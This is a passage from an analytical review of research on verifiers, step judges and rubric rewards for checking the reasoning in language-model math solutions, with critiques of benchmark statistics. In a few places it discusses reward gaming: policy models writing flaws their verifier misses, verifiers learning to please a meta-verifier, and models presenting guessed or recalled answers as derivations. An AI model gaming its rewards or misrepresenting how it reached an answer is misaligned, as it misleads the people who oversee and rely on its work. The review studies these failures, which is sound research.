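Wang and colleagues then used verifiers to train Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning for 300 steps. The policy model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 only if the verifier approved both its answer and its reasoning. The problems came from WebInstruct, a dataset that, according to *GRPO-VPS* (2026), covers physics, mathematics, business and economics.

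In the earlier example, two of eight solutions reach the right answer, one by a careful derivation and one by cancelling the 6s. An answer-only reward gives both an advantage of +0.75. If the verifier catches the cancellation, the average reward falls to 0.125 and the advantage becomes +0.875 for the derivation and −0.125 for the cancellation, so training discourages the cancellation. If the verifier misses the error, both advantages stay at +0.75. GPT-OSS-120B missed 54% of the false-positive solutions in PRIME. It should do better on training solutions, which include the obvious cases that the filter removed.

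The main comparison used GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier in both conditions, so that only the reward rule differed. The scores are the percentage of correct final answers.

| Test | 8B, answer only | 8B, answer and reasoning | 14B, answer only | 14B, answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.04 | 29.64 | 28.85 | 37.14 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.65 | 22.40 | 21.61 | 30.73 |
| Beyond-AIME | 7.94 | 10.94 | 11.27 | 18.58 |
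| GPQA-Diamond | 37.18 | 45.45 | 45.17 | 50.66 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.91 | 31.00 | 41.26 | 31.60 |
| MATH-500 | 83.20 | 86.40 | 85.00 | 91.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.90 | 66.12 | 68.86 | 69.61 |
| Average | 37.12 | 41.70 | 43.15 | 47.07 |

The stricter reward did better in 13 of the 14 comparisons. This result is evidence against the August 2025 claim by Liu and colleagues that process verifiers showed no substantial advantage over outcome verifiers in reinforcement learning.

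The exception was a large fall on SuperGPQA, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 285 graduate disciplines, where the 14B model dropped from 41.26% to 31.60%. The paper describes the improvements as consistent and doesn't discuss the fall. Checking the reasoning doesn't seem to cause it by itself, because the 14B model scored 40.44% when GPT-OSS-20B gave the rewards under the same strict rule. Something particular to the training run that produced the fall may be responsible, in which case the gains could also depend partly on that run.

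The paper reports one run per condition, so the size of such effects is unknown, but the other verifiers give a rough idea. CompassVerifier and Math-Verify in practice also reward only the final answer. The 8B models trained with them averaged 34.17% and 35.04%, compared with 37.12% for the answer-only reward from GPT-OSS-120B. For the 14B model, the averages were 40.68%, 39.07% and 43.15%, respectively. These three rewards all ignore the reasoning, yet their results differ by about three to four points, not much less than the four to four and a half points or so gained by checking it. Some of that spread must come from Math-Verify's trouble with formats, but CompassVerifier's answer accuracy on PRIME is almost the same as GPT-OSS-120B's.

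Similar caution applies to the AIME gains. Each year's test has 30 problems, so the 8.29-point rise on AIME 2024 means the model solved about two and a half more problems on average. The model attempted each problem 16 times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but not the chance that a few problems happen to suit one trained model. Scores rose on all three competition tests for both model sizes, which is stronger evidence than any single gain.

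### An R² from five verifiers

The team also reports that a verifier's overall accuracy on PRIME predicts how well a policy model trained on its rewards will perform. They compared the PRIME scores of five verifiers with the average test scores of the policy models trained on their rewards. R², the share of the variation explained by a straight line, was 0.937 for the 8B model and 0.920 for the 14B model.

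| Verifier that gave the rewards | Overall accuracy on PRIME | Trained 8B model, average | Trained 14B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.29% | 34.17% | 40.68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.23% | 34.40% | 42.20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.32% | 37.16% | 42.14% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.74% | 41.26% | 44.82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.64% | 41.70% | 47.07% |

Five points can lie close to a line by chance. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a 95% interval for the 8B figure runs from about 0.35 to almost 1, and the interval for the 14B figure starts at about 0.25. The two figures also don't independently confirm each other, since they use the same five verifiers.

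The calculation leaves out Math-Verify, although the team trained both models with it. Including it lowers R² to about 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.85 for the 14B model. One reason to exclude it is that it is a rule-based program whose score lies below the range the team set out to cover. But a developer choosing a verifier would probably want it included, and training with it produced a better 8B model than training with either of two verifiers that scored at least seven points higher on PRIME.

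The five verifiers also differ in model family. The two best are GPT-OSS models, while the policy models and two of the other three verifiers belong to the Qwen3 family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that verifiers tend to accept solutions resembling their own and improve results more when they come from a different family than the solver. If this also holds in training, the GPT-OSS models would have made better reward models for Qwen even if they had scored no higher on PRIME. The same study finds that a verifier's accuracy alone can be misleading about how much it helps in choosing among solutions.

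One comparison does favour PRIME's emphasis on reasoning. If answer accuracy replaces overall accuracy for the same five verifiers, R² drops to about 0.55 and 0.44, mainly because CompassVerifier checks answers well but the models trained with it were the weakest of each size. This result is promising and worth testing with more verifiers, but five are too few to rely on when choosing between two with similar scores.

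### Scored on final answers again

Every test in the training experiment counts correct final answers. Models whose reasoning was checked during training got more answers right, but the tests don't show whether their reasoning became sounder. The paper concludes that the stricter reward makes the model learn "robust and generalized reasoning patterns", although nobody measured what share of the trained models' correct answers came from flawed reasoning.

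The gains could plausibly come from sounder reasoning, but they could also come from other rules in the verifier's prompt. The prompt instructs the verifier to reject solutions that are cut off or very repetitive and, in the published version, those without any working. A reward that enforces these rules could teach a model to write complete solutions, and so reach more right answers, even if it made as many invalid inferences as before.

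The training rewards rose steadily and then levelled off, but they can't show whether the reasoning improved. The policy model was trained on rewards from the same verifier, and a policy model can get more reward by writing flaws that its verifier misses. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) uses a more suitable kind of test, a benchmark that grades whole proofs, on which its model scored 57.6%. For PRIME, experts could mark right-answer solutions from the two 14B models without knowing which reward had trained each. A lower false-positive share under the stricter reward, on the same problems, would be direct evidence that the reasoning had improved.

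## Inequality problems: correct bounds with gaps in the proof

PRIME's annotators recorded whether a solution's reasoning was sound, but not what was wrong with it. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) check solutions for four separate kinds of flaw, including missing justification. Their benchmark, IneqMath, consists of Olympiad-level inequalities, where the right answer is often easy to guess but hard to prove.

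### Turning a proof into a question with an answer

Inequality problems usually ask for a proof, for example that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b, so they have no final answer to check. Sheng and colleagues convert such problems into two kinds of question. A bound problem asks for the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, and the answer is 2. A relation problem asks which of ≤, ≥, =, <, > or "none of the above" belongs between a + b and 2√(ab). International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, or people of similar standard, wrote 200 new problems of these two kinds for the test.

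A model can often answer either kind by trying a few values. Setting a = b = 1 in the bound problem gives 2 ≥ C, which proves that no constant above 2 works. Trying more values can't prove that 2 works for every a and b, but the model can guess that it does, because the extreme value in such problems often occurs where all the variables are equal.

In one relation problem, GPT-4.1 found that the two sides were equal when a, b and c were all 1, and that the left side was smaller when they were 1, 4 and 16. Those two trials rule out every option except ≤ and "none of the above". GPT-4.1 correctly chose ≤ but didn't prove it.

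### A right constant from a false argument

Another problem is to find the smallest C such that abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C for all positive numbers a, b, c, d and e that add up to 5. The answer is 5. The sum of products stays the same if every variable takes the value of the next one, and OpenAI's o4-mini inferred from this that the maximum must occur where all five are equal. Each number is then 1, and the sum of products is 5.

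This trial proves that C must be at least 5, but the claim about symmetry is false. Symmetry means that shifting the values at one maximum gives another maximum, not that the values are equal. The sum ab + bc + cd + de + ea has the same symmetry, so o4-mini's argument would again give a maximum of 5, but a = b = 2.35 and c = d = e = 0.1 give about 6.01.

The reference solution uses the symmetry only to let e be the smallest number. It rewrites the original sum as e(a + c)(b + d) + bc(a + d − e). Factors with a fixed total have their largest product when they are equal, so the first term is at most e(5 − e)²/4 and the second at most (5 − 2e)³/27. These two bounds add up to 5 − 5(e − 1)²(e + 8)/108, which is at most 5. The solution by o4-mini has no comparable steps to prove the bound, and writing out its symmetry argument in more detail would not supply them.

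### The five judges and their agreement with people

A solution counts as correct only if all five language-model judges accept it. The final-answer judge extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. It accepts √2/2 in place of 1/√2, but not 6.28318530718 in place of 2π.

The special-case judge rejects a solution that infers a general inequality from a few values, but allows such values for exploring the problem or disproving a claim. The gap judge looks for important claims without support, such as "a numerical check confirms" with no numbers. The approximation judge rejects calculations with rounded values, such as 1.414 for √2. The calculation judge picks out the arithmetic and writes Python code to check it.

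Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions to a separate set of easier problems. A single model had agreed poorly with people when asked to judge everything at once.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Flawed solutions accepted | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Special cases | 91% | 6 of 42 | 1 of 38 |
| Logical gaps | 96% | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
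| Approximation | 96% | 2 of 39 | 1 of 41 |
| Calculation | 71% | 22 of 32 | 1 of 47 |

In these counts, "flawed" refers only to the kind of flaw each judge checks for. The counts are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures, on the assumption that a "positive" is a sound solution. The paper doesn't specify this, but the opposite reading would mean the calculation judge rejected 68 of 79 solutions, while on the test problems it rejects only about 7%. The paper's four examples of judge errors also all show a judge accepting a flawed solution.

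On this reading, the judges are mostly too lenient, and the calculation judge misses about two thirds of the errors it should find. The agreement figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 80 solutions to choose a model for each judge. For the gap judge, agreement ranged from 65% to 96% depending on the model.

One of the gap judge's mistakes was accepting a false-positive solution. The problem asks for the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C when all three variables lie between 0 and 1. The solution assumes "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1 and finds a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27. It then gives 4/27 as the answer. This is correct, and the expression reaches 4/27 at x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1, but the solution never considers y = 0. The judge accepted the solution because the working after the first assumption was complete.

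### Scores before and after the step checks

IneqMath's leaderboard lists the share of test problems that each model answers correctly and the share whose solutions also pass the step checks. The limits are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Model and output limit | Right answer | Right answer, all steps accepted | Share of right answers rejected | All solutions: passed special-case judge | All solutions: passed gap judge |
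|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% | 95.5% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30,000 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 36% | 87.5% | 63.0% |
| o3, 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% | 96.5% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 10,000 | 66.5% | 23.5% | 65% | 95.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 40,000 | 73.0% | 9.5% | 87% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| Grok 4, 40,000 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| o1, 40,000 | 68.0% | 7.5% | 89% | 28.5% | 19.0% |
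| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% | 32.0% | 3.5% |

The first seven models are within ten points of each other in answer accuracy, but their scores range from 7.5% to 47.0% once the judges have checked the steps. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on the leaderboard but ranks 21st of 55 entries overall. The newest models listed date from August 2025.

The paper's headline result, that even top models such as o1 score below 10% after step checks, partly reflects its limit of 10,000 tokens. Under that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right answer to only 7.0% of the problems, presumably because it often ran out of tokens. Raising the limit to 30,000 increased its score after step checks from 6.0% to 43.5%. The paper's claim that longer outputs bring limited gains is therefore true of o1 but not of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

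Some later work on IneqMath scores only final answers. *MHA-RAG* (2025), a study of how to give models worked examples, reports 65% for the small model Qwen3-4B on the easier problems. On the test problems, the same model scores 44.0% on the leaderboard for answers alone and 5.5% once the steps are also checked.

### Training a verifier not to invent flaws

The IneqMath judges are general models following prompts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that DeepSeek trained specifically for proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, had a model write the proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, those with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and those with a fatal error or critical gap scored 0.

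The verifier reads a proof without a reference solution, lists any problems and gives a score. In reinforcement learning, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, as long as it used the required format. If it gave 0.5 to a proof that the mathematicians had scored 0, its reward was 0.5.

As in PRIME, a verifier gets full credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if its reason is wrong. If a mathematician gives o4-mini's symmetry argument a 0, a verifier that also gives it a 0 earns the full reward, even if it cites an arithmetic mistake that isn't there.

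Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's analyses on whether the reported problems existed and justified the verifier's score. The researchers trained another model to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. An analysis that reports the nonexistent arithmetic mistake should now receive little or no reward, even if its score for the proof is right.

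The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. Mathematicians' ratings of analyses from before and after training would be better evidence.

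The second check also let DeepSeek label new proofs without human labellers in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the second check confirms or dismisses the problems it reports. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no problem is confirmed in any analysis, the proof is labelled complete.

Repeating the analysis helps only with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw per analysis, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. With a 1% chance, this falls to 47%. A flaw that it never detects ends up in the training data in a proof labelled perfect. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

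They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the self-assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless proof can still get a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but it gets nothing if it rates the proof as complete.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and repeatedly revised the best ones, with 64 analyses of each. Mathematicians then graded the proof the verifier scored highest. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, the graded proof had passed all 64 analyses.

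These results are much stronger evidence of sound reasoning than correct final answers, because people read the proofs. They don't show how much the second check contributed, since the paper doesn't test a proof writer trained without it. Shao and colleagues also report that their model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems they put together, but their own verifier graded those proofs.

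### Does a strict judge punish brevity?

Reasoning models do much of their work before they write the final solution, so a strict judge may reject a short write-up of an argument that the model had worked out in full. This could explain why only 14.0% of Grok 4's solutions pass the gap judge even though it has the most right answers. The leaderboard doesn't give the length of its solutions, so this is a guess.

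Brevity can't explain most of o1's failures. It answered 68.0% of the problems correctly, but only 28.5% of its solutions passed the special-case judge. On at least 39.5% of the problems, therefore, o1 gave the right answer but this judge rejected its solution, usually because it justified a general claim with a few trials. The prompt had also asked every model for clear and rigorous steps.

The objection is more convincing for stronger models, which seldom make that mistake. The step checks lower o3's score by 35 points. The three step judges other than the gap judge together reject at most 23% of its solutions, so at least 12 of those points depend on the gap judge alone.

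That judge rejected only one of the 40 solutions that people had found free of gaps, which suggests it is no stricter than they were. But those people may have been too strict.

The approximation rule seems too strict. In one of the paper's examples, a solution uses rounded cosines to show that a sum for a particular triangle is greater than 114. It gets about 114.7, and the exact value is about 114.63. The judge rejects the step even though the rounding error is too small to change the conclusion.

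A better way to separate brevity from error would be to ask whether the writer could fill the gap without changing the argument. In another example, o4-mini has to minimise (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² with a + b = 1. It says that symmetry puts the minimum at a = ½ and that the second derivative confirms this, but it doesn't calculate the derivative. The calculation takes one line: the second derivative of (x + 1/x)² is 2 + 6/x⁴, which is always positive, so the function is convex and the symmetric point is its minimum. o4-mini supplied this calculation when it criticised and revised its own solution. Adding a line like this would not fix its argument about the five numbers.

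If most gaps were of the first kind, a chance to revise should raise scores a lot. Sheng and colleagues tried one round of self-criticism on 40 problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with steps checked rose from 43% to 48%, a gain of about two problems. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the model may not have identified which steps the judge required.

Experts can also be too lenient and accept false-positive solutions. The paper presents one o4-mini solution as a rigorous proof that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ 13/3 for a triangle whose sides add up to 3. The solution correctly shows that the squares add up to at least 3 and that abc is at most 1, and then adds 3 and 4/3. But an upper bound on abc doesn't give a lower bound on the sum. The same reasoning would prove that a² + b² + c² + 4abc ≥ 7, but sides of 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2 give about 5.5. A second solution that the paper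 marks as correct relies on an inequality that fails when u = 0.1 and v = w = 1.

DeepSeek's middle score partly answers the objection, since a sound proof with omitted details gets 0.5 instead of failing outright. But a proof with a minor error also gets 0.5, so the score alone doesn't show which flaw a proof has. DeepSeek's verifier also requires a proof of anything the solution cites from a paper, whereas the IneqMath gap judge accepts standard results, such as the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, without proof.

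A proof assistant such as Lean replaces these judgements with a fixed rule. It checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts a step only if that step follows from earlier ones. Writing such proofs is much harder for the models. When the IneqMath team translated its problems into Lean, the best specialised prover it tried solved 14.0% of them with 32 attempts per problem. *IneqAgent* (2026) combines a language model with symbolic algebra to write Lean proofs of inequalities, and allows up to two hours per problem.

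## Why models write correct answers they have not derived

In some false-positive solutions, the flawed step produces the correct answer, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In others, the written steps lead to a different result or to none, but the solution still ends with the correct answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) investigated where these unsupported answers come from and then trained a model to write fewer of them.

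### Six types of flaw

The team collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH, OlympiadBench and the 2023 AMC. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each one for errors and explained how a flawed argument had still reached the right answer. The researchers turned these explanations into a draft list of types. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then judged the solutions and revised the list. They could search the web and consult language models, so their verdicts weren't entirely independent of models.

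| Type of flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | The solution tests a few small values and asserts that there are no other solutions. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | It gets the imaginary part of a number wrong, but the question asks only for the real part. |
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | It rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without checking that x is positive. |
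| Unverified assumptions | 18 | It assumes that an extreme value occurs where all the variables are equal. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | It finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. |
| Miracle Step | 21 | It solves a wrong equation, gets −827, and then writes the correct answer, 73. |

These flaws differ a lot in severity. Many neglected preconditions can be fixed with one extra line, such as a remark that x is positive because the problem contains log x. The reasoning behind the probability of 9/20 would have to be replaced with a new argument.

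A Miracle Step is a jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. A step verifier should catch it easily, because 73 plainly doesn't follow from −827. But a process reward model (PRM) that estimates the chance of a right answer could still give the line with 73 a high score.

### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

In the example with 73, the model's equation had 3600 on the right-hand side. The equation gives 73 if that number is 900 instead. The model may have remembered the answer from its training data, or it may have worked out the correct equation without writing it down.

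To test for recall, Yuan and colleagues had the model answer problems with no written reasoning and looked for the correct answer among 64 candidates. They found it for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the problems with other types of flaw. They conclude that Miracle Steps are linked to shortcuts in which the model recalls the answer, including from pretraining.

The gap fits that explanation, but with 64 candidates, even a small chance of guessing correctly adds up. If the candidates were independent attempts, a 1.5% chance of success on each would find the answer 62% of the time, and a 2.7% chance would find it 83% of the time. The chance also depends on the range of possible answers. Sixty-four random guesses between 1 and 20 would include the right number 96% of the time, but only 6% of the time for an AIME answer, which can be anything from 0 to 999. If the Miracle Steps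 happened to fall on problems with small whole-number answers, that alone could explain the gap.

The counts are also small. The taxonomy has 21 Miracle Steps, so if the probe used those problems, the 83% represents at most 17 or 18 of them.

On easy problems, a model may also reach the correct answer by doing some of the calculation internally. Redwood Research's *recent llms can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of fairly easy competition problems correctly with no written reasoning. Its score rose to 51% when the prompt included irrelevant text, such as a string of numbers, before the answer. Irrelevant text shouldn't help a model remember an answer, but it could let the model do more computation before answering. Internal calculation probably explains fewer cases in the small models that Yuan and colleagues trained, which are far less capable than Claude Opus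 4.5.

A model can also use a rule of thumb, as o4-mini did when it set its five numbers equal to find a maximum. The correct answer would then appear among the candidates even if the model had never seen the problem and couldn't solve it.

Separate evidence indicates that models have memorised some of these problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that Yuan and colleagues later trained, on problems with the end of the text removed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, it still correctly answered 43.2% with the longest excerpts and 15.0% with the shortest. A model can sometimes guess how a question ends, but this is much harder when most of the text is missing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 10% of MATH-500 correctly from the first 40% of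 each problem.

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base answered only two or three of the 30 shortened problems correctly at each length. These correct answers are unlikely to be guesses, because each problem has a thousand possible answers, but they are too few to suggest that the model had memorised most of the test. Recall is therefore a more likely explanation for Miracle Steps on MATH than on AIME.

A better probe would change the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) makes small edits that alter a question's meaning, on the reasoning that a model relying on memory will keep giving the old answer while one that computes will adapt. In the example with 73, changing 437 to 440 in the problem would make the correct answer 72. A model that still jumped to 73 would almost certainly be recalling it.

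A clear case of recall would show that the answer was available to the model, but not that the model used it in a particular solution. The correct answer was also among the candidates for 63% of the problems with other flaws, where the error in the written solution is often enough to explain the answer.

### Stronger models on 32 selected problems

Yuan and colleagues also had people check solutions by four leading models of 2025 to 32 problems, with one solution per model and problem.

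| Model | Right answers | False-positive solutions | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers chose these problems because they had tended to produce false-positive solutions, so the shares would probably be lower on a random selection. The results show that stronger models can fail in the same ways, but 32 problems are too few to rank the models precisely. GPT-5's true share on problems of this kind could be from about 5% to 31%. The difference between GPT-5 and o4-mini is too large to be explained by chance, but some of it may reflect how the models write. The annotators noted that o4-mini often shortened or left out steps, which made its solutions harder to assess.

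One problem is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini and Claude wrote that the sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit and claimed, without proof, that the last digits repeat from there. They do repeat every 20 rows, but one match isn't enough to show it. For example, the sums of rows 2 and 4 (2 and 12) end in the same digit, but the sums of rows 3 and 5 (5 and 27) don't.

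Another problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. Claude found the only pair by trial, described some failed attempts to find others, and concluded that there were none. The model need not have remembered the answer to either problem, since a few trials were enough to find it.

### Counts for models from 2026

More recently, in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) counted solutions that reach the right answer through what they consider an invalid shortcut, such as a guess, a remembered formula or a numerical search, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. Their 3,528 solutions cover mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

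| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
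| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Some shortcuts look like Miracle Steps with an explanation attached. When asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the answer was a parabola, wrote "I've seen this" and then added a two-line justification. That remark is more direct evidence of recall than the probe gives, although a model's description of how it found an answer isn't always accurate.

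Some of the shortcuts are valid proofs, however, so the percentages are not shares of false positives. In the main example from mathematics, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size from the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and multiplies primes until the product matches. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer, although Ren and colleagues object that it shows only that the candidate fits. The model avoided the number theory that the problem was meant to test, but a step verifier should accept the solution.

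The count also leaves out ordinary errors. The team ran a ProcessBench-style step checker on solutions with correct answers, and the checker flagged about 85% of the shortcuts and 53% of the solutions counted as clean. If some of the flagged clean solutions do contain errors, the table misses those false-positive solutions.

Three language models voted on whether each solution was a shortcut, and none of them judged its own work. Compared with experts' labels on about 300 solutions, the vote missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call all their figures lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, but whether the vote undercounts depends on how common shortcuts are. At these error rates, it would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were shortcuts, which may be true of most models in the table. The error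 rates may not apply beyond the expert-labelled set, though, because that set deliberately included many suspicious solutions. On easy problems, the vote flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, well below the 17% false-alarm rate. The table's percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

Newer versions of a model usually took fewer shortcuts. The percentage of all solutions, right or wrong, that used shortcuts fell from 49.5% in GPT-5.1 to 37.0% in GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

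Ren and colleagues also tested why models take shortcuts, by telling three models not to and letting them decline to answer. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Right answers without a shortcut fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had known a proper derivation but preferred the shortcut, right answers without a shortcut should have risen. This suggests that models mostly take shortcuts when they can't find a derivation and have to answer anyway. In mathematics, however, milder instructions raised right answers without a shortcut from 41.8% to 44.6%, so the models could derive some of the answers they had been guessing.

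*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts a narrower kind of failure, in which a solution passes a numerical check but uses operations the problem doesn't allow. It found 50 such solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol in one setting and 16 in another, 43 by GPT-5.4 Pro, 13 by Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are totals rather than shares, and the GPT models attempted more of the problems.

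### Using a marking scheme as the reward

To discourage false-positive solutions in training, Yuan and colleagues replaced the answer-only reward with a score from a marking scheme, or rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate 10-point scheme for each problem. Yuan and colleagues instructed the model to accept any valid method and to describe specific things a marker could see in the solution, avoiding vague terms such as "rigor". Their example was a proof that four points form a square. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square.

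The team began with 10,000 problems and removed about a tenth of them because Gemini's answer was wrong. The method therefore can't use problems that are too hard for the model that writes the schemes. *AutoRubric* (2026) avoids this dependence by building schemes from the steps that a model's successful solutions have in common. But a flaw that most of those solutions share could end up in the scheme.

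Gemini then scored solutions to the remaining problems, and the researchers trained a much smaller model, based on Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict Gemini's scores. The smaller model reads the problem, the scheme and the solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. In the reinforcement learning stage, its reward was 1 minus a tenth of the difference between its score and Gemini's. The researchers checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores by hand and found 12 too high and 7 too low.

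This rubric reward model detected false-positive solutions better than two alternatives. Its F1 score, calculated here for flawed solutions instead of sound ones, was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general 4-billion-parameter model asked to find flaws and 0.38 for a PRM. It had the advantage of using a marking scheme that a much stronger model had written for the problem. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were false positives.

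For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 200 steps with the same problems and settings. In one run, the reward depended only on the final answer. In the other, it was the rubric score divided by 10, so a careful derivation might earn 1 and cancelling the 6s might earn 0.4.

The rubric reward also changes how training treats wrong answers. If all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, an answer-only reward gives each of them 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A rubric might give one of them 0.6 for a mostly sound attempt. Any improvement could therefore come from this partial credit, from penalising false-positive solutions, or from both. A third reward that used the rubric score only when the final answer was right, and gave 0 otherwise, would separate the two effects.

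### What improved, and who checked it

The main result is for "verified" pass@1024 on AIME 2024, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of 1,024 solutions has both the right answer and sound reasoning. The model trained with the answer-only reward scored 26.7% (8 of the 30 problems), and the model trained with the rubric reward scored 62.6% (about 19). The rubric-trained model also did better on the other three test sets and with fewer solutions per problem.

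Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the verifying, had also written the marking schemes and supplied the scores that the reward model learned to predict, so the check was not independent of the reward. If the policy model had learned to write flaws that Gemini overlooks, the check would have overrated it.

The researchers tested for this by having people mark about 860 solutions with right answers, some from each trained model.

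| Reward in training | Solutions with right answers | Flawed according to people | Flawed according to Gemini | Flawed solutions that Gemini accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 403 | 152 (37.7%) | 185 (45.9%) | 8 |
| Rubric | 457 | 153 (33.5%) | 204 (44.6%) | 1 |

Gemini rarely accepted a flawed solution from either model, and did so less often for the rubric-trained one. This is good evidence that shared blind spots don't explain the main result. The paper also claims that Gemini raised very few false alarms, but people judged 93 of the solutions it flagged to be sound, about a quarter of the total. The 98.1% precision the paper reports is actually how often people agreed with Gemini when it accepted a solution.

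Even a few such mistakes can inflate pass@1024, since one accepted solution is enough for credit. Because Gemini made them more often on the answer-only model's solutions, correcting for them would probably widen the gap between the two models.

In the human marking, the false-positive share fell only from 37.7% to 33.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The number of right answers rose more clearly with the rubric-trained model. If the sample was four solutions to each of the 170 problems, as the paper's other counts suggest, the percentage of solutions that were both right and sound rose from 37% to 45%. Most of this gain comes from solving more problems, not from a lower rate of flawed reasoning among right answers.

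The 71% fall in Miracle Steps, from 175 to 50 in a separate count, appears to conflict with this, but it covers only the Miracle Steps that the marking could detect. The count leaves out solutions to which Gemini had given full marks, because the researchers reasoned that a rubric reward couldn't correct flaws that Gemini doesn't detect. In the same count, neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, but outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118.

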